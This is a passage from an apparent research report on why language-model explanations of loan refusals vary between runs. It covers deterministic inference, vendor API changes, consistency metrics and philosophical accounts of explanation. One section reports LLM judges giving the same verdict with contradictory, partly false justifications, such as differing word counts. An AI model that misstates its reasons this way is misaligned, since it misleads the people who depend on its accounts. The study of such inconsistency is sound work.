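
Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to perform each sum in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The software is slower, though, because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. The researchers timed it on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, generating 1,000 texts of around 100 tokens each. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

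LMSYS built the method into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In its tests, 50 trials in normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode gave the same output every time. Even so, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and work that must be reproducible.

In SGLang the mode applies to every request on the server, including those that don't need it. Gond and colleagues tested a server handling 11 requests at once, of which only one had to be reproducible. Making all 11 deterministic cut the output from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, still produced 911, by checking only the request that needed it:

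1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way.
2. It recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps everything up to the last match, takes the next token from the recomputed version and continues from there.

Since disagreements are rare, the server seldom has to discard many tokens. When Gond and colleagues made every request deterministic, LLM-42 had to regenerate 11% of the tokens on the worst of eight workloads and under 3% on the others. A bank could use a system like this to make only its refusal letters deterministic and run all its other requests at normal speed.

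Most language models run on 16-bit numbers, so Yuan and colleagues tried storing numbers with more digits. They gave one reasoning model (a model that writes a long reasoning trace before answering) a set of mathematics problems and compared its greedy outputs across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Over 90% of the outputs differed somewhere between setups with 16-bit numbers, but only 2.2% did with 32-bit numbers. Full 32-bit computation doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. This needs about a third less memory than the full 32-bit version and kept the share of outputs that differed below 3.4%. Using more digits makes ties less likely to flip but can't rule it out, so fixing the order of the additions is a stronger solution.

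Their results also show that rounding can change a model's answers as well as its wording. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 setups. If the bank's language model wrote a reasoning trace and then made the loan decision itself, a change of hardware could change both the decision and the explanation.

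The most recent proposal, from November 2026, alters the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to avoid near-ties by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest scores, and m is the target lead of z₁ over z₂. The penalty is zero if the lead is larger than m. The target is twice the size of a near-worst-case rounding effect, because rounding could lower z₁ and raise z₂ at the same time.

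On school mathematics problems, training with this penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% compared with ordinary training on the same material. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer changes. The penalty makes near-ties less common but doesn't eliminate them, so it can't guarantee identical text. The trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and training on mathematics did not make answers to programming tasks more consistent.

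This approach has a further problem for explanations because the penalty increases the lead of whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it is correct. A model trained this way might name income more consistently even if the classifier had relied on debt.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the result of a repeatability test can depend on the length of the text. With texts of 512 tokens, the gap between one model's leading scores stayed exactly the same at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed in about half of the positions at batch sizes of 8 and 16. A bank that tested only the longer texts could wrongly conclude that server load did not affect its explanations.

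### Settings that customers can no longer change

All these remedies require the user to control the server, or at least to be able to request greedy decoding. Customers of the large AI companies use the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and these companies have been removing the relevant settings.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, can fail if they set temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. In August, Anthropic had already removed all three from the main functions of its Python library. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned errors for any values other than the defaults, according to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. The older Claude Sonnet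 4.6 apparently still accepts other values, since a note from November 2026 describes what happens when a request changes these settings.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top_p unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which stops the model from reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so their users can't request greedy decoding. Users of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but only if they give up the reasoning. Under the same rule, developers must also stop requesting token probabilities, which could have shown a bank from a single response that "debt" was a close second to "income". The bank must instead repeat the request many times and count how often each word appears.

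Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that, according to Google's migration guide, these two models accept the three settings but ignore them, and future generations will return an error. An error is safer because a developer who sets the temperature to zero and gets a normal response has no reason to suspect that the model is still sampling. Google (2026) released Gemini 4 Argon in October with a separate list of API changes, which developers who rely on temperature should check before switching.

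Even where a customer can still set the temperature to zero, the company controls how its servers batch requests and round numbers. A bank that needs identical text on request would have to run an open-weight model on hardware it controls, using one of the deterministic modes described above. That means buying or renting processors and giving up the strongest commercial models. If the bank only needs a record of what it told the applicant, saving the letter is far cheaper.

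### Different training runs, different reasons

Retraining a model can also change the reasons behind a decision, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples.

In *Explanation Sensitivity to the Randomness of Large Language Models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to classify newspaper articles, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally accurate, but a feature attribution method gave different explanations for them. The researchers conclude that studies should describe the distribution of explanations across training runs, because the explanation from one run may be atypical.

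One plausible cause is that the training data contain several clues that work equally well. Different seeds could then produce models like the bank's two imaginary classifiers, one relying on debt and the other on postcode, and their explanations would differ because they rely on different clues.

A fixed seed removes this variation only while the hardware stays the same, as Leventi-Peetz and Östreich found with networks that classify cats and dogs. Bogaert and colleagues also tried a simpler model based on the kind of text features a researcher might choose by hand. Its explanations were stable, but it was less accurate.

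A bank that keeps its trained classifier avoids the problem. But it has less control over the language model that writes the letters, because the vendor decides when to replace the model.

### What identical text leaves open

If the bank removes every source of randomness, the same prompt on the same system always returns the same letter, but nothing in the software keeps the answers to differently worded prompts consistent. An employee who asks "Why did the classifier refuse this loan?" might get income as the main reason every time, while a colleague who asks "What led to this refusal?" might get debt every time. Different wording gives the model a different input, which can change its scores much more than rounding does.

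The "same system" condition is also hard to meet. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may change the numerical results, even if each setup is repeatable by itself. To regenerate a letter, the bank would need to preserve the prompt, the model, the software and the type of hardware.

With a commercial model, the bank can't preserve all of this. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's identifier, and ordinary requests to it now return an error. A bank that relied on that model to regenerate its letters would have lost them less than halfway through the 25 months that Regulation B requires. Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 2026, so a bank that repeated an old request would receive a letter from the newer model.

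## How much do generated explanations change from run to run?

Changing one word in an explanation can preserve its meaning or reverse it, so a count of distinct texts, like the 80 about Feynman, is a poor measure of how much explanations vary in meaning. Researchers have several other measures, which can give very different results for the same set of texts.

### Scoring the ten loan texts

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of pairs in which the two texts are identical, character for character. The bank's ten texts form 45 pairs and none match, so the score is 0. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists exact match among the usual tests of consistency. It makes some sense for lists of scores but is close to useless for prose, because ten paraphrases would score 0, the same as ten unrelated stories.

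The Jaccard index ignores wording and compares the sets of factors that two texts cite:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of factors that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. Two texts that both cite income and debt score 1. If one cites income and debt and the other cites income and length of employment, they share one factor out of three and score 1/3. Among the 45 pairs, 29 score 1 and 16 score 1/3, for an average of 0.76. The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set instead, which raises the average to 0.82.

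Neither version measures which factor comes first or what the text claims about it, so "your income was too low" and "your income counted in your favour" match because both cite income. A high score also applies only to the prompt tested. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of scientific decision-making, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected the same genes when researchers repeated a request. When the researchers compared two wordings of a prompt, the overlap was still 1.00 for Claude but only 0.15 for Gemini.

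Agreement on the main reason is the share of pairs with the same factor first. Ten pairs agree on income, three on debt and one on employment, so agreement is 14 out of 45, or 0.31. This measure covers only the first factor.

Entropy measures how widely the main reasons are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of texts that give reason i. If all ten texts gave the same main reason, the entropy would be 0 bits, and an even three-way split would give 1.58, the maximum for three reasons. The 5–3–2 split gives 1.49, close to that maximum. But entropy doesn't depend on which reason has which share. If the next batch had five texts for debt, three for employment and two for income, the entropy would again be 1.49 bits, although most applicants would read something different.

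| Measure | Score for the ten texts | Score if all ten agreed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | whether the reasons differ |
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.76 | 1 | ranking, and what the text claims about each factor |
| Agreement on the main reason | 0.31 | 1 | all other factors |
| Entropy of the main reason | 1.49 bits | 0 bits | which reasons are common |

A bank could accurately cite the Jaccard index as evidence that its explanations are stable, and a critic could accurately cite the entropy as evidence that they are not. Agreement on the main reason is poor, and this seems the most relevant measure for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change first.

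The last three measures also require someone to turn each text into a list of factors and decide whether "low earnings" and "insufficient income" are the same factor. Pawar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by making their models choose from a fixed list of factor names, which reduced the share of ranked positions that changed between runs.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, the May 2026 paper on image classification that defines reproducibility by feature overlap, turns the overlap into a five-step scale:

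| Overlap of features across runs | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | not reproducible |
| 1–33% | weakly reproducible |
| 34–66% | moderately reproducible |
| 67–99% | strongly reproducible |
| 100% | perfectly reproducible |

The researchers defined this scale but did not apply it, because their experiment had no repeated runs. The definition also doesn't specify how to calculate overlap across more than two runs. Averaging the overlap between pairs of loan texts gives 76%, which makes the texts "strongly reproducible". Taking the share of all cited factors that appear in every text gives one in three, since only income qualifies, and makes the same texts "weakly reproducible".

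### Comparing whole texts

Listing factors by hand is slow, so many researchers use software to compare the texts directly. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), a paper on scoring creativity, researchers had language models extract evidence from the same answer five times, then scored the five versions with Self-BLEU, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to similar texts. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

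cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity compares two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. But texts on the same topic get similar embeddings even if they make opposite claims. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the opposite claim scored as more similar than the near-paraphrase.

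In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The program was supposed to flag any rewrite that scored below 0.60, but it accepted all 56 meaning-changing rewrites that Frias gave it. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so some of them scored lower than this reversal. According to Frias, this happens because a reversal often changes only a word or two, whereas a paraphrase replaces most of the words.

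Better embedding models reduce the problem. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best models scored the paraphrase higher about 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests used small sets of examples, but they are still a good reason not to accept a high cosine similarity as proof that two refusal letters give the same reasons.

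The measure can also miss differences that don't involve negation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated interpretability, a language model wrote five descriptions of what activates one internal feature of a small model, each based on different samples of text. One was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". The five descriptions had an average similarity of 0.88, but their scores on a test of how well they predicted the feature's activity ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. Some of that range may be noise in the test, because near-identical descriptions of another feature also got very different scores.

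Grouping texts by mutual entailment is meant to capture meaning more directly. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and texts that entail each other go in the same group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the texts, so paraphrases don't count as variation.

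This method works best for short answers. If every loan letter mentioned one small detail that the others left out, no two would entail each other, and the ten letters would form ten groups with an entropy of 3.32 bits. A program that compared only the cited factors would sort the letters into two groups, of eight and two, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. A program that also compared the main reason would form three groups, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. Splitting the letters into single claims before comparing them would help, but the program would still have to recognise entailment reliably. Frias tried an entailment model in place of cosine similarity. It separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites fairly well on one set of texts, with a score of 0.83, but hardly better than chance on a separately written set, with a score of 0.53.

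### The same decision for different reasons

The clearest case of stable decisions with changing justifications comes from human resources. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models write 320 performance reviews and career statements based on 80 invented employee profiles. Each model then judged every text 90 times at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text stayed within a word limit, and justifying each answer.

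The judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala's software extracted the core of each one, which could be a number, a quotation or an assertion, and grouped those that were nearly identical. The score is the share of runs in the largest group:

| Question about the text | Runs in the largest group of justifications |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
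| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review contain the required fields? | 72% |
| Does the review include a specific phrase on areas for growth? | 99% |

A judge could give the same verdict on the word limit in two runs but put the length at 185 words in one and 192 in the other. At least one of those justifications must be false, because a text has only one length. The 35% score for action-oriented language is less worrying. Judges cited "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both words could be good evidence. Shergadwala suspects that some justifications listed the required fields while others just confirmed that all were there, which is the same claim in more or less detail. A low score can therefore mean that some reasons were false, that the judge chose among several true ones, or that only the style changed.

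The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count words better. But the result shows that a test that records only verdicts can miss large changes in the reasons, even at temperature zero.

Statistics that correct for chance can make near-perfect agreement look much weaker. On one question in Shergadwala's results, the judges agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, was only 0.52. If nearly every answer is "yes", chance alone might produce 99.6% agreement, and 99.8% is only halfway from there to perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for such cases, gave 0.996. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) applied another chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha, to older explanation methods. Using five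 repeated explanations per document, they found SHAP steadier than LIME and a rule-based method called Anchor.

In other tasks, the decision changes along with the reasons. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports an experiment where three models decided 500 legal disputes, with 20 runs per question. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found that the answers simply gave the arguments different weight. A bank that let a language model decide on loans could face the same problem.

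### Where the variation occurs

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling* (Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić, 2026) studied models that help human operators monitor computer networks. Four open models running on local machines each analysed each of 360 network flows 30 times, producing 43,200 responses. The flows, which are records of traffic between computers, came from the public dataset UNSW-NB15.

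Turner and colleagues measured the accuracy of the majority vote and the entropy of the answers, among other things, to assess the decisions. They embedded the explanations and treated those far from the centroid, the average position of a set of explanations, as outliers. They found that a model could be accurate on a single pass and still vary in its decisions or explanations over 30 passes. The instability in the explanations was uneven and often consisted of isolated outliers on particular flows, with the other runs close together.

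This pattern is hard for an operator to notice. If one run in 30 produces an outlier, an operator who requests five explanations has an 84% chance of seeing no outliers. Because the method relies on embeddings, it may have missed explanations that used the usual words to make the opposite claim, and some of the outliers may just have had unusual wording.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a related pattern for DeepSeek, which answered 44 factual questions about one scientific paper in eight separate runs. No run stood out, since the average similarity between any two runs was between 0.63 and 0.70. Similarity varied much more between questions. It was 0.92 for the publication reference and 0.75 for descriptions of the data, while answers to open-ended questions varied more from run to run. Explaining a loan refusal is more like answering an open-ended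 question than giving a publication reference.

Some systems are much steadier. NEURON, a clinical system, cited almost the same factors across 30 runs. *LIFT* (2025) presents a language model fine-tuned to predict dangerous truck driving and rank the factors behind it. Over ten runs at temperature 1, the importance scores of some factors overlapped so much that their order was unstable. Lowering the temperature separated the scores, and below 0.6 the rankings were more consistent than those of a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model.

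### How similar are explanations from different models?

A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* (Andersson and Wang, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, provides one. It compares explanations by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models explained 20 pieces of Python code, and explained why 20 software requirements had been labelled as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (for example, how fast it should be). Each model received a short and a detailed prompt for every item, at temperature zero, which gave 240 explanations. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the thesis measures differences between models and not between runs.

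| Models compared | Code, short prompt | Code, detailed prompt | Requirements, short prompt | Requirements, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.816 |

These are averages over 20 items, and individual pairs ranged from 0.609 to 0.948. With the detailed prompt, explanations of requirements were significantly less similar than explanations of code. Andersson and Wang also labelled the structure of 120 explanations by hand, including whether each referred to the specific input or stayed general. They found that models that wrote similar texts could still organise them differently.

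Three models from competing companies scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on average, while eight runs of a single DeepSeek model scored 0.66 in the study of the scientific paper. These results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and lengths of text differed, so they don't show that one model disagrees with itself more than three models disagree with each other. Andersson and Wang also note that cosine similarity has no fixed threshold for "high". A bank that wanted to use the measure should first find out how its own letters score when they give the same reasons in different words, and when they give different reasons in similar words.

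### Deliberately producing contradictions

Explanations that contradict each other are a more serious problem than explanations that merely differ, and researchers were looking for contradictions before today's chatbots existed. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, studied a model that read a premise and a hypothesis, decided whether the premise supported or contradicted the hypothesis or did neither, and explained its answer. They searched for contradictions in four steps:

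1. They took one of the model's explanations, such as "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. They wrote contradictory versions automatically, by removing a "not" or by swapping in a phrase typical of a different answer.
3. A second model, trained to work backwards, proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the first model to give the contradictory explanation.
4. They gave the first model the new hypothesis and checked whether it produced exactly that explanation.

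For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the original hypothesis was that a guy was outside in the snow. When the hypothesis was changed to say that the guy was outside, the model now explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test examples, Camburu and colleagues found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the examples. The true number could be higher, because the search counted only exact matches. But three manual scans of the model's explanations found no contradictions, so contradictions were probably rare in ordinary use.

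The researchers changed the input each time, so the experiment did not measure variation from run to run. A deterministic model could have produced all 540 pairs. Repeating a request would not reveal this fault, so a bank would have to compare the letters of similar applicants to find it.

### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs are too few to estimate the proportions in the loan example. If a reason has a true probability p and the runs are independent, the standard error of its share in n runs is

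SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For income, with p = 0.5 and n = 10, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so five letters out of ten are compatible with a true share from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.05 and the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Reducing the margin to five percentage points takes about 385 runs.

The other scores for the ten letters are just as sensitive to a change in one letter. If one fewer letter had cited employment instead of debt, the average Jaccard index would have been 0.87 instead of 0.76. With one more, it would have been 0.69. The average covers 45 pairs, but those pairs come from only ten independent letters.

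Small samples also make explanations look steadier than they are. In Shergadwala's test of the 200-word limit, the largest group contained 33% of justifications with five runs, 21% with 30 and 19% with all 90. With five runs, the figure can't fall below 20% even if every justification is different. Entropy has the same problem because a few runs can easily miss a rare reason. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the standard estimate of entropy over groups of meanings is too low with few samples, and proposed a correction. If the loan reasons had true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, batches of ten would give an average entropy of 1.32 bits instead of 1.49. Agreement between pairs of runs does not have this bias.

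Finding only the most common reason takes fewer runs than estimating its share precisely. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and the less stable questions needed 15. The loan letters need more runs because only half of them name the leading reason, income. In a sample of ten letters, income would be the single most common reason about 66% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 60 letters.

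Yagubyan's 11 runs were also among the 50 used to determine the correct answer, which makes agreement with that answer more likely. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes the same flaw in its analysis of how soon an average settles. The final average included every run, so every series had to "stabilise" by its last run. This accounted for 48 of the 98 cases, and the researchers declined to recommend any fixed number of reruns.

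Thirty runs may be too few to reveal a rare fault. If none of 30 explanations is an outlier, the true outlier rate could still be almost 10%. The bank would need 89 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of 30 on average.

More runs help only if the probabilities stay the same. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a simulation based on a language model's repeated ratings of the same tasks. To pass, a trial needed a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings from different repeats. The simulation used between eight and 500 samples per rating, with 500 trials at each size, and none passed. At 500 samples, which would have taken 748,000 requests, the typical median correlation was only 0.57. Random noise should have largely averaged out by then, so the remaining differences must have been in the ratings themselves. A bank that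 sent 100 requests in one afternoon would get a good estimate for that afternoon. To learn whether the proportions last, it would have to spread the requests over days or weeks and compare the batches.

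## Does failing to reproduce disqualify a text as an explanation?

The ten loan texts give three different main reasons for a single refusal. Someone who concludes that none of them is an explanation is probably reasoning like this:

1. An explanation of a decision reports what produced it.
2. What produced a past decision is fixed.
3. So a correct report must be the same every time.
4. A language model's texts are not the same every time.
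5. So a language model's texts are not explanations.

This would disqualify all ten texts, including the five that put income first, even if the classifier refused the loan mainly because of income.

The doubtful step in the argument is the inference from a fixed cause to a single correct report. Few people would deny that the cause of a past decision is fixed, at least for a classifier that refuses this application every time, or that language models produce varying texts in ordinary use. Decisions that come from a random draw need separate treatment.

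### Published versions of the argument

Honegger made a similar argument, claiming that a method whose explanations change at random cannot be accurate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, which appeared in September 2026, argues more broadly that language models lose reproducibility "by construction" because every output is a sample from a distribution over possible texts. The paper accepts this for a marketing draft but calls it "disqualifying" for consequential decisions such as estimating an insurer's reserves, and cites guidance for US banks in support. All three authors are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and propose an alternative class of models trained directly on numerical records.

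The paper defines a system as reproducible if it always returns identical outputs once the input, configuration and release version are fixed. By that definition, "by construction" is too strong, because a random seed is part of the configuration, and software like SGLang's deterministic mode returns identical text once the user fixes the seed. The paper concedes that a language model at temperature zero is deterministic if the hardware and software are. Its more important objection is that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. This objection is about faithfulness and would apply equally to a letter that came out the same every time.

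The paper's examples are also mostly numbers, such as an insurer's reserve estimate, which should be the same tomorrow. It is less clear that the reasons given for a decision must also stay the same. The paper's own design still uses a language model to put a quantitative model's conclusions into prose. If a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans and a language model only to write the letters, an outsider with the classifier and the application could reproduce a refusal. The paper's objection is therefore more relevant to a bank that lets a language model make the decision.

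Other researchers treat variation as a problem but not as proof of error. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classify the ways explanations go wrong. They call an explanation "misleading" if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. They call explanations "contradictory" if they conflict even though the prediction is accurate and the explanations are faithful, and they put unstable explanations in this group. In their classification, an explanation can therefore be faithful and still change from run to run. The causes they give include the random sampling in methods like LIME and the fact that several very different explanations can sometimes be equally good.

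*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly treats the outputs of repeated SHAP runs on one query as a distribution of explanations. But its reruns can include retraining the model, so some of the differences between explanations may come from differences between models.

### Two true reports of one decision

The philosopher David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He gives the example of a car crash caused by, among other things, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each has its own causes, such as the childhood that made the driver reckless. Nobody could describe the whole history, so every answer to "Why did the cars crash?" is partial. One person can cite the tyre and another the driver, and both can be right.

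A simple calculation can also have more than one true explanation. Suppose the classifier is a points system that approves applicants with at least 50 points, and this applicant has 45. Five more points for income would have led to approval, and so would five more for debt. One letter could say that the income was too low given the debt, and another that the debt was too high given the income. Both would be true. The argument from reproducibility fails here because the cause is fixed, but each letter gives only part of it.

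Lewis lists seven ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. For example, the information might be false, too sparse, or not the kind the listener wants. Failing to reproduce is not on the list. He also declines to settle whether an unsatisfactory explanation is a bad explanation or no explanation at all, because people say either. That seems sensible for the loan letters, since an applicant whose letter gives a false reason has the same problem whether the bank calls it a bad explanation or stops calling it an explanation.

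Lewis's account allows an explanation to be incomplete but not false. If the classifier never used length of employment, the two letters that cite it are wrong about the causal history, regardless of what the other eight cite.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, goes further and makes the right answer depend on the question. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A doctor would attribute the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and two things besides the wording determine what the question asks:

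- The contrast class is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back. "Because he was hungry" only answers the latter.
- The relevance relation is the kind of factor that the questioner wants to know about, such as medical causes or legal responsibility.

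A refused applicant might ask why a neighbour with the same income got a loan. If the neighbour owed less, the answer is the applicant's higher debt. The applicant might also ask why the bank approved their own application two years ago. If they had the same debt then but earned more, the answer is their lower income now. Under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders have a similar choice of comparison.

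This defence of the ten letters is weaker than it looks, because the bank employee asked the same question every time. The prompt did not specify a comparison, so the language model may have used different ones on different runs and answered each version correctly. But an applicant who receives a letter about debt can't tell which comparison it is based on. The bank could fix this by specifying the comparison in the prompt and stating it in the letter, which would make the claim clearer to the applicant and easier for someone else to check.

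Van Fraassen also warns that answers to different questions can't always be combined. The town planner takes the faulty brakes as given and points out that the accident need not have happened without the shrubbery. The mechanic takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about the brakes. In the points example, the letter about income assumes the debt stays the same. An applicant who found a better-paid job but borrowed more to move house might be refused again, even though the letter was true.

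Critics have objected that van Fraassen sets too few limits on what can count as relevant. He does require a factor to be scientifically relevant before the context can select it, and in the loan example the classifier provides a fairly clear limit. If length of employment had no effect on the classifier's output, it cannot be the reason for the refusal, whichever question is asked.

The general approach is also controversial. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that the truth of an explanation depends on which factors the context treats as relevant. If it is right, answering different unstated questions isn't enough to make the income and debt letters both true. They could still both be true on Lewis's account, which only requires that income and debt both belong to the causal history.

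### A set of explanations instead of one

Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that any explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong for some inputs. Li proposes replacing the single best explanation with a "Rashomon Explanation", a set of explanations with similar fidelity that the system combines into a final one.

To illustrate the problem, Li simulated 10,000 credit scores with this formula:

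score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Here history is the length of the credit history, inquiries are credit checks by lenders, delinquencies are missed payments, and utilization is the share of available credit in use. Li trained five kinds of model on the simulated data, and all had low error. Li used SHAP to measure how much each factor mattered on average. The results differed between models, although all had learned from the same formula.

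They did not differ by much, though. All five models put inquiries first and history second, as the true formula does. They differed only in the order of the last two factors, which are almost tied in the formula at 25 and 24. Three models put utilization ahead of delinquencies, and two did the reverse. If the bank's ten letters had varied only this much, every applicant would have received the same main reason.

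Li's example also compares explanations of five different models, so it doesn't show that one decision by one model can have several equally faithful explanations. Li uses "fidelity" to mean how closely an explanation matches the real relationship between the factors and the outcome. That relationship might differ from the one the classifier relied on when it refused a loan. Li's practice of combining explanations before using them is more useful to the bank. A letter that listed every factor the classifier relied on would depend less on chance than one picked at random from ten.

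### How many of the ten letters can be true?

Two different reports can both be true, but some reports exclude each other. If "main reason" means the factor that contributed most to the refusal, income and debt can't both be the main reason. This limits how many of the letters can be right, even if nobody has examined the classifier.

Suppose a batch of letters falls into k groups, each naming a different main reason, and let s₁ to sₖ be the groups' shares of the batch. Let tⱼ be 1 if reason j really was the main reason and 0 if it was not. The share of letters that are right about the main reason is

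T = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + sₖtₖ

Because the decision is fixed and the reasons exclude each other, at most one of the t's can be 1. So T is either zero or the share of a single group, and it can't exceed the share of the largest group:

T ≤ max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The largest group of loan letters, five of the ten, lists income first. At most 50% of the letters can therefore be right about the main reason.

| Actual main reason | Letters that are right about it |
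|---|---|
| income | 5 of 10 |
| debt | 3 of 10 |
| length of employment | 2 of 10 |
| something else, such as postcode | 0 of 10 |

The ceiling does not estimate accuracy, because the letters don't show which row of the table is correct, and the most common reason could be wrong. If all ten letters had named income, the ceiling would have been 100%, but all ten could still have been wrong. The ceiling also doesn't mean that a letter naming income has a 50% chance of being right, since that depends only on whether income was the main reason.

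The calculation is exact for these ten letters but not for future ones, because small batches make explanations look more consistent than they are. If the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true ceiling would be 50%, but the ceiling calculated from batches of ten would average about 55%.

The ceiling also depends on the letters using "main reason" in the same sense. If the income letters compared the applicant with people who only just passed, and the debt letters compared them with all applicants, both groups could be right, and the ceiling would rise to their combined share of 80%. In general, the ceiling is the largest combined share of any set of groups whose letters can all be true together. If "main" only meant "most worth mentioning", there might be no ceiling. Lewis makes this point about people who disagree over "the cause" of the crash. They disagree about which part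 of the causal history matters most for some purpose, and they could all accept that the other causes were real.

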